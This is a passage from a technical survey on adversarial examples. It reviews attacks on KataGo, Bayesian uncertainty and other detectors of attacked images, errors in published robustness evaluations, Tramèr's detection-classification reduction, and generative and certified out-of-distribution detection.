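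These results do not show whether web-scale data protect against small perturbations chosen by gradient attacks. Adversarial training still seems necessary against those. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, scored 0% on a visual reasoning test with attacked images and 60% after adversarial training. Huang and colleagues took networks that had learned general visual features through DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and trained them adversarially on ImageNet. The best network reached 56.42% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

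### Rare positions in Go

Go is another test of the sparsity view. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but it loses to amateurs.

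The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. Such rings hardly ever occur in normal games, so KataGo had seen few of them in training. These positions are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attacker reaches them through legal moves rather than by slightly altering an input. But this is the kind of failure one would expect where training data are scarce.

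KataGo's developer tried to fill this gap in the training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games started from hand-written ring positions, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that KataGo now defended well against the original attacker. But a retrained attacker used another kind of ring to beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. The attacker still won 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

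A few tenths of a percent is not much training, so Tseng and colleagues also tried using more. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. The new attacker won 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even when the program examined 65,536.

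The new attacks mostly used rings of different shapes and sizes, or different groups of stones inside them. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. Replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer did not help either, since a retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough attacks might still produce a robust program, because defending against any one attack takes little computation, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

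### What this means for the sparsity view

Sparse training data is part of the problem, since adding images to adversarial training makes networks more robust even when their design stays the same. But a few hundred million examples, far fewer than the covering argument would require, were enough to protect nearly three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images, so networks do generalize robustness to regions where they have no examples.

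Networks become more robust with more training data, but they use the data inefficiently. Adding generated pictures helps even when the generator saw only the original training set, which suggests that ordinary adversarial training leaves much of the information in the original pictures unused. The rounding step in Schmidt and colleagues' second problem removes the need for extra data because it builds the right rule into the classifier. The Go program KataGo never learned the corresponding rule about rings of stones, even after training on many of them. The most robust networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* still had perceptual manifolds of about 250 dimensions, far more than photographs have. A complete explanation therefore has to cover why networks learn so little from each example, as well as which examples they lack.

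## Can Bayesian uncertainty detect adversarial examples?

Real Bayesian networks only approximate the ideal one in Gal and Smith's theorem, so they may not be uncertain enough about attacked pictures for a detector to reject those pictures. The first experiments, in 2017 and 2018, suggested that they were uncertain enough, but stronger attacks and a check of the published code have since overturned most of those results.

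### The early results

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) attacked fully connected MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Under a one-step attack similar to FGSM, an ordinary network gave confident wrong answers, even when the digit still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong answers, but the entropy of their predictions rose as the perturbation grew. Li and Gal also used an iterative attack that pushed every digit towards "0". By the time a dropout network classified an image as a 0 with high confidence, the image had begun to look like one. They described these results as initial.

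*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST, including dropout. The FGSM attack targeted the average prediction of 100 sampled networks. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell quickly, but uncertainty rose on all three measures, including mutual information. Random noise had a very similar effect. Rawat and colleagues concluded that the networks treat both kinds of change as a move away from the training data. If so, a detector based on this uncertainty would also reject harmless noisy images.

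Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tried more attacks and added two datasets of colour pictures, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. They ran each picture through a dropout network $T = 50$ times and measured how much the predictions varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t\rVert^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big\rVert^2$$

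Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from run $t$. If all the runs agree, $U$ is 0. With two classes, if half the runs give the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, $U$ is 0.48. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series for mutual information, so the two measures should behave alike.

Feinman and colleagues combined this measure with an estimate of how densely the training pictures of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. The combined detector had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. But on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty depended on how long they ran the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. When they stopped it as soon as the label changed, uncertainty was higher than on the original picture 83.4% of the time. This fell to 4.0%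 when they let it run well past the decision boundary. An attacker who didn't know about the detector could therefore lower the uncertainty just by running the attack for longer. The density estimate still detected most of these pictures.

Smith and Gal then tested a ResNet on photographs of cats and dogs, with dropout only in the layers they had retrained. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 against the basic iterative method with a budget of 5/255, but 0.56 against FGSM, hardly better than guessing. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07 against the iterative attack, so the network was nearly always more confident about attacked pictures than about unattacked ones. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it must have been low on the attacked pictures too. It could separate them only because it was usually even lower on the unattacked ones.

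Smith and Gal reported that the iterative attack changed 76% of this network's labels with dropout off and 90% with dropout on, using the same weights. These results conflict with their statement that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, though they did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' two measures. Three of the ten used a second neural network to spot attacks. Three looked for unusual patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Two compared the statistics of natural and attacked pictures, one blurred the input, and one measured dropout uncertainty.

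An attacker who knew about the detectors evaded all of them, and on CIFAR-10 the changes to the images stayed invisible. One detector, a network trained to recognise attacked MNIST digits, caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Two of the failures also weaken the idea that adversarial examples are visibly off the manifold. PCA separated attacked digits from natural ones only because the attacks had brightened border pixels that are almost always black in MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10, where Feinman and colleagues' density estimate was higher for the closest adversarial example than for the original picture 80% of the time.

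Dropout uncertainty was harder to evade. When Carlini and Wagner used their usual attack, which did not take the detector into account, the detector caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then added the uncertainty to the attack's objective, and the detector still caught 60%. The new objective was numerically hard to optimize because the uncertainty depends on probabilities, which barely change over much of the input space and then change abruptly, so no single weighting of the objective's terms worked throughout the search.

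Their next attack left the uncertainty out of the objective. They fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which gave $K$ slightly different networks, and minimised

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_j(x')_i$ is network $j$'s score for class $i$, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. Each term in the sum falls until network $j$ prefers class $t$ by a margin of κ. Once all $K$ networks agree on the wrong class, other dropout patterns usually agree as well, and the uncertainty is low.

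This attack succeeded 98% of the time, though the detector forced it to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still too faint to see but more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. They explain that fooling many dropout patterns at once is about as hard as making an example that transfers to another network. Disagreement between networks therefore protects a classifier only to the extent that adversarial examples fail to transfer. Of the examples they made for one MNIST network, 90% also fooled a second network trained on different images of digits.

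### Low uncertainty on a Gaussian process

Dropout's failure leaves open whether a more faithful Bayesian model, such as a Gaussian process, would do better. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found in *How Wrong Am I?* that even simple thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made the attack aim at uncertainty too. They looked for the smallest perturbation δ that gave the wrong class a confidence above 0.95 and left the uncertainty no higher than on the original input:

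$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{unc}(x+\delta) \le \text{unc}(x)$$

The search succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty barely increased the perturbation needed. For MNIST 3s and 8s, the average per input value was 0.029 without the condition and 0.030 with it.

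Many of these examples also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Examples made for an ordinary network did not have that effect, so the two Bayesian models seem to share weaknesses in their uncertainty estimates as well as their labels. The experiments were small, with two classes per task and only 750 training examples for the Gaussian process.

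### The vanishing-gradient theory

Carbone and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks should be hard to attack in the first place, because off-manifold gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved this for flat manifolds in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). If a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, its loss has no gradient along the manifold, so an attacker can follow only the part of the gradient that points off it. They showed that this part averages to zero in an infinitely wide Bayesian network.

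One can see why from the average prediction of the equivalent Gaussian process, which is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training examples:

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

For an infinitely wide, fully connected network, the similarity $k(x, x_i)$ depends only on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$ and on their dot product $x \cdot x_i$. Suppose all the data lie in a flat space through the origin, and an attacker moves $x$ a small step perpendicular to it. No training example has a component in that direction, so $x \cdot x_i$ stays the same. The length of $x$ changes only in proportion to the square of the step, so the prediction has zero slope in that direction.

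The conclusion is stronger with the RBF kernel, because a step of length $h$ off the flat space multiplies every similarity by the same factor, $e^{-h^2/2\ell^2}$, where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. The average prediction shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so the attacker can make the model unsure but not confidently wrong. Like Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the argument does not apply to curved manifolds.

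Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. also reported experiments in which real Bayesian networks were robust. HMC networks supposedly kept 97.0% accuracy under PGD on MNIST. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng et al., 2021) likewise found a Bayesian network much more robust than an ordinary one, but used attacks generated against the ordinary one. This result measures how well attacks transfer and is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who targets the Bayesian network itself.

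### Errors in the published tests

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the public code behind several of these claims and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks.

One mistake was to average the gradients of many networks when the attack should have targeted their average prediction. Let $p_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives the correct class, and $\bar p$ the average over the networks. The gradient an attacker needs is

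$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla(-\log p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

a formula that Rawat and colleagues had derived in 2017. It gives most weight to the networks that are still right. A plain average gives every network the same weight. Suppose one of two networks assigns the correct class 0.99 and the other, already fooled, assigns it 0.01. The gradient of $-\log p$ is proportional to $1-p$, so if both networks are equally sensitive to the pixels, the fooled one contributes 99% of the plain average. In the correct formula, each contributes half.

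Another mistake was to apply softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software expects raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, this turns a predicted probability of 1 into $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23. The loss can then rise by at most 1 however wrong the network becomes, while the ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Some networks also had such large scores that the gradient rounded to zero for many images of digits, a problem Croce and Hein had found elsewhere. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 to find the perturbations, then tested those perturbations on the original networks.

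| Inference method, MNIST | Attack | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Variational inference fits a simple distribution, here a separate bell curve for each weight, to the posterior. PGD appeared slightly weaker than FGSM in the reported figures, which was a sign that something was wrong. Bortolussi and colleagues had also reported robustness to attacks that use no gradients. But the corrected PGD attack found adversarial examples for nearly every digit, so any attack that left accuracy high must have missed them.

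Feng and colleagues accept the vanishing-gradient theory and dispute only the experiments. The theory explains how averaging could remove sensitivity in directions in which the data do not vary. But averaging did not make the gradients vanish in the networks people trained, and much of the apparent effect came from rounding.

Smith and Gal's code had different problems, besides applying softmax twice. Their network normalised each picture using statistics of its batch, and they tested clean, noisy and attacked pictures in separate batches, so those statistics could help tell the groups apart. They also clipped the noisy pictures, whose values ran up to 255, to the range 0 to 1. This made them nearly identical and gave them very low mutual information, which explains why attacked pictures seemed uncertain by comparison. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the detector did no better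 than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

### Four inference methods under the same attacks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks using HMC, dropout, variational inference on the weights, and a newer form of variational inference that compares the functions the networks compute. They used MNIST with a budget of 0.3, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) with 0.1, and CIFAR-10 with 8/255. Each PGD attack took 40 steps and averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks at every step.

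With a small convolutional network, accuracy under PGD was between 0.5% and 0.7% on MNIST for all four methods, and between 5.4% and 6.7% on FashionMNIST. An ordinary network of the same design scored 1.1% and 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, where HMC would have taken too much computation, a larger Bayesian network scored 4.2% to 5.3% and its ordinary counterpart scored 4.7%. The Bayesian networks had no significant advantage at smaller perturbation budgets either.

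To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and rejected the most uncertain ones first. They measured accuracy on the remaining pictures at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results. If the network gets every clean picture right and every attacked one wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked pictures first, which raises accuracy to 100% by the halfway point. The worst detector rejects all the clean ones first and lowers accuracy to zero, while random rejection leaves it at 50%.

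Feng and colleagues give the extremes of this score as 12.5 and 87.5, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly as the detector rejects more pictures. But each rejection also leaves fewer pictures over which to calculate accuracy. After a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of the pictures, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$, so rejecting a quarter raises it to 67%, not the 75% that a linear change would give. The exact extremes are about 15 and 85.

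The combined attack in the table first takes 40 steps to make the network's prediction wrong, then another 40 to lower the network's total uncertainty, without exceeding the original perturbation budget.

| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
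| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

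The FGSM scores are high partly because FGSM fails on some pictures, which raises accuracy before any are rejected. These scores also help to explain the early optimism, since Rawat and colleagues used only FGSM, and one of Li and Gal's two attacks took a single step. Ordinary PGD defeats nearly all the detectors, although it isn't designed to evade them. It keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network's uncertainty is lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same effect when they let their iterative attack keep running.

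### Does better inference help?

HMC, the most faithful of the four methods, had the best detection scores under PGD and the combined attack. On MNIST it scored 60 under the combined attack, compared with 17 to 27 for the other methods, so better inference may help a little. But 60 is much closer to random rejection than to a perfect detector, and on FashionMNIST HMC scored 41, which is worse than random.

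Part of HMC's lead may have other causes. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 MNIST digits, and a network trained on fewer digits should be less certain. They also report its accuracy on unaltered digits as about 96% in one place and 99.3% in another, which makes the set-up hard to judge. The attack may also have been weaker against HMC, because ten sampled networks give a noisier estimate of the average if HMC's samples differ more from one another than dropout's do. Of the three approximations, the newest scored lowest on MNIST under the combined attack, so detection did not improve steadily with the quality of the inference.

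These results look very different from Gal and Smith's, whose momentum attack changed at most 32% of an HMC network's labels. That attack combined gradients from single sampled networks, so it did not account for the average prediction, much like the attacks that mistakenly averaged gradients. It also used smaller budgets and was tested on a simpler artificial dataset. Feng and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so it is unclear how well Gal and Smith's network would resist a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues' own HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and they leave open how robust larger ones would be.

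### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Bayesian networks are often used to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of clothing sent to a digit classifier, but an attacker can target that ability. Feng and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar pictures in equal numbers and scored rejection in the same way. Without an attack, the MNIST networks scored about 84, close to the maximum. The researchers then used PGD to alter only the unfamiliar pictures, to make the networks less uncertain about them. The scores of the three approximate methods fell to between 15 and 20, which means that the networks rejected almost every genuine digit before the clothing. HMC's score fell to 47. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, the scores dropped from around 79 to 15.

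A picture of clothing is far from all the digits, yet a small change was enough to make the networks classify it with high confidence. We would expect this if Salvatore and colleagues are right that the confident regions of ordinary networks extend close to nearly every possible picture. The result also means that averaging over networks with these approximate methods does not remove those regions.

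An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack in which Galil and El-Yaniv altered images to lower the confidence of ordinary and dropout networks in their correct predictions and raise it in their wrong ones. Someone who used confidence to decide which predictions to trust would then discard correct ones and keep wrong ones. The attack requires the true labels, which a real attacker may not have.

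### Adversarial training for Bayesian networks

Since Bayesian inference alone gives so little protection, some researchers have combined it with adversarial training. In 2018, Liu and colleagues trained a distribution of weights on adversarial examples. Zimmermann showed a year later that the resulting network was much less robust when the attack averaged gradients over many sampled networks. Feng and colleagues add that adversarial training may account for all the robustness that was left. In 2022, Doan and colleagues found that this kind of training can make the sampled networks nearly identical, which removes the disagreement that epistemic uncertainty depends on, so they added a term to the training objective to counteract this.

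Feng and colleagues object that these methods are no longer properly Bayesian. Adversarial training replaces the training pictures with altered ones that depend on the current network, so the final distribution is not the posterior for the original data. This is a good reason to distrust the resulting uncertainty estimates, but it does not show that the networks are easier to fool. The studies measured only whether the labels stayed correct under attack, not whether a Bayesian network with adversarial training could also detect the attacks that still succeed.

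## Can any detector recognise adversarial examples reliably?

Bayesian uncertainty fails, but a detector could use many other signals. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier, given enough computation. Refusing a suspicious picture may therefore not be much easier than working out what it originally showed, although it seems to be.

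### From a detector to a classifier

In Tramèr's proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse an input. It is robust on a picture $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either refuses or gives the correct label. From such a detector we can build a classifier that never refuses. Given a picture $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
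2. If the detector refuses, search the pictures within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

This classifier is right whenever $\hat x$ is within ε/2 of $x$. If the detector labels $\hat x$ in step 1, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search will succeed, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat x$. The search may find another picture $x'$ first, but $x'$ is within ε/2 of $\hat x$, which is within ε/2 of $x$, so $x'$ is within ε of $x$ and its label is also correct.

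If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, the construction turns it into a classifier that is robust on at least 90% of them at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr cites was robust on about 79% at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing every picture that has a differently classified picture within ε/2 of it. If an attacked picture is at distance ε from its original, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, and the robust classifier labels that midpoint correctly. If it labels the attacked picture wrongly, the two labels disagree and the detector refuses the picture. However, the detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.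 In principle, the option to refuse about doubles the perturbation budget that can be defended against.

### Information and computation

The classifier in this proof may be impossible to run in practice, because step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for a picture that a neural network accepts, and no known method is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. The theorem therefore limits what a model can learn from a given amount of data, but it doesn't rule out that detection is easy to compute while classification is not.

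Tramèr argues that a very robust detector should still surprise us, because researchers do not know how to turn extra computation into robustness and the evidence suggests that data is the bottleneck. That argument is slightly weaker now that generated pictures can improve adversarial training even when the generator was trained only on the original training set. Extra computation can therefore get more robustness out of the same data. However, this computation happens during training, whereas the classifier in the proof uses it on each new picture.

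The reduction also applies to Gal and Smith's ideal Bayesian network, which may refuse every slightly altered photograph. If it confidently accepted the unaltered ones, searching around each refused picture for one the network accepts would recover the correct label. Ideal uncertainty estimates would therefore provide nearly everything needed for robust classification, which makes it less surprising that real networks fall short of them.

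### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Many papers report only how often a detector raises false alarms and how often it misses an attack, so Tramèr combined these rates into a cautious estimate:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false alarms} - \text{missed attacks} - \text{ordinary errors}$$

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the result implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table includes detectors by Feinman, Miller, Roth, Raghuram and their colleagues, as well as the local-dimension measure and a generative classifier from 2019.

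| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST, L2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

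The Raghuram result on MNIST cannot be right. It allows perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace an image with a real digit from another class. Most of the other teams had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of these defences. The result claimed for Roth's detector has no remarkable implications, but it could still be wrong.

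Certified methods, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit the factor of two closely. The certified classifier that Tramèr examined had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both perturbation limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This agreement is suggestive, but Tramèr notes that the reduction means less for certified methods, because unlimited computation would certainly help with certification by making it possible to check every point around a picture.

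### Modelling the inputs directly

A detector can also work without the classifier, by estimating how probable each picture is. A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ from the training pictures, and the detector rejects any picture whose density is below a threshold, because the classifier has probably seen too few similar examples to be reliable on it. PixelDefend showed that attacked pictures tend to get lower densities, but so do pictures with harmless noise.

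In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that the idea can fail even when nobody has tampered with the pictures. Their main model, Glow, is a normalising flow. It uses an invertible function $f$ to turn each picture into a point $z$ with a simple normal distribution, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

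where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. They measured the result in bits per input value, with fewer bits for more probable pictures. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 for the house numbers of SVHN. Over 3,072 values, that gap makes a typical house number about $10^{990}$ times as probable, by density, as a typical picture of the kind the model was trained on.

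The same thing happened with a model trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on MNIST digits, and with two other types of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also gave higher densities to house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. Averaging five Glow models did not change the result, so uncertainty about the weights was probably not the cause. Pictures of a single colour got the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per value.

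Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to variance. If a normal distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, data with the same mean but variance $s^2$ have an average log-density of

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which rises as $s^2$ falls. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the distribution. For a simplified Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the preference for house numbers whatever the weights are. Making pictures greyer also raised their likelihood.

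A second explanation is that the most probable point may not resemble anything the model would produce. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, where it is about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre, called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore tested whether likelihoods were typical, not just high, and detected several of the difficult cases. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the typical set, and infer from their own test that the failure of a likelihood test does not prove the model wrong.

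Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single bell curve that such models usually assume for $z$, which may not suit real data. Replacing it with a mixture lowered the likelihood the model assigned to unfamiliar pictures in both the clothing–digits and CIFAR-10–SVHN pairs.

These explanations are compatible, and the repairs may well be good enough for detecting unfamiliar pictures. Adversarial examples are harder to detect because each one starts from a photograph whose likelihood is already typical, and an attacker who can compute the likelihood can add it to the attack's objective to try to keep it typical.

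### Generative classifiers

A generative model can also replace the classifier. It learns a density $p(x \mid y)$ for each class, and Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Such a classifier has to model the whole image, whereas an ordinary one needs only the features that separate the classes. If no class explains the image well, it can refuse to classify it. But its choice between classes depends only on the ratio of their densities, which is extremely sensitive in high dimensions. Tiny differences at each pixel value multiply across the image, as they did with PixelCNN's likelihoods, so a slight error in either density can produce a confident wrong answer.

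An early generative classifier for MNIST, analysis by synthesis (Schott and colleagues, 2019), fitted a separate variational autoencoder to each digit. It was robust for its time, but a network trained with a modified form of adversarial training later did better against three types of attack. The generative classifier in Tramèr's table reportedly detected or correctly classified at least 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a perturbation size of 26/255. By Tramèr's reduction, this would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 13/255. That is well above anything adversarial training had achieved, so the evaluation probably missed stronger attacks.

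Diffusion models estimate densities better. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it once for each class label, and picks the label that gives the best result. A related but less direct design trains a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, classifiers of this second type got 71% to 82% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and withstood attacks better than networks with other kinds of pretraining but worse than the best adversarially trained ones. Huang and colleagues found that this second design relies heavily on randomness, and that its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages over the random choices. It does not use Bayes' rule as diffusion classifiers do, so its weakness is only indirect evidence about them.

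### Training networks to be unsure

Ordinary training never rewards low confidence, so Hein and colleagues filled half of each batch with noise images and penalised confident answers on them. In a stronger version, they first searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, then penalised the confidence there.

On CIFAR-10, the stronger version raised the AUROC for telling attacked noise from real pictures from 0.035 to 0.999, and the test error fell slightly. But when the attacker started from CIFAR-10 test pictures, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the AUROC rose only from 0.034 to 0.512, which is about as good as guessing. Training had made the network less confident near noise, but had much less effect near photographs.

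This method gives no guarantee. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained one by combining a classifier with simple density models of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Far from the training data, the combined model's confidence provably approaches $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, instead of growing as it does in ReLU networks. They also proved limits on confidence within a ball around noise images, but these limits were useless when Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applied them to L-infinity changes around real pictures.

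Outlier exposure, a standard remedy, trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such a network separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.6%. The AUROC fell to 3.7% when an attacker could change each pixel value in the house-number images by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

Their own method uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with an interval and calculates an interval that must contain each neuron's output. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes $2a-b$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence anywhere in the ball around the input, and training lowers that limit for unfamiliar pictures. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a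 CIFAR-10 class, no change of up to 0.01 per input value could raise the confidence above 22.7%.

For a network trained on house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures was 98.1% at a radius of 0.03. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the similar pictures of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the strictest version guaranteed an AUROC of only 54.2% at a radius of 0.01. It also reduced the AUROC without an attack from 84.3% to 70.0%. A milder version had an AUROC of 85.6% without an attack but guaranteed only 42.3%.

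Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee into a separate small network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that a picture is familiar. The combined prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

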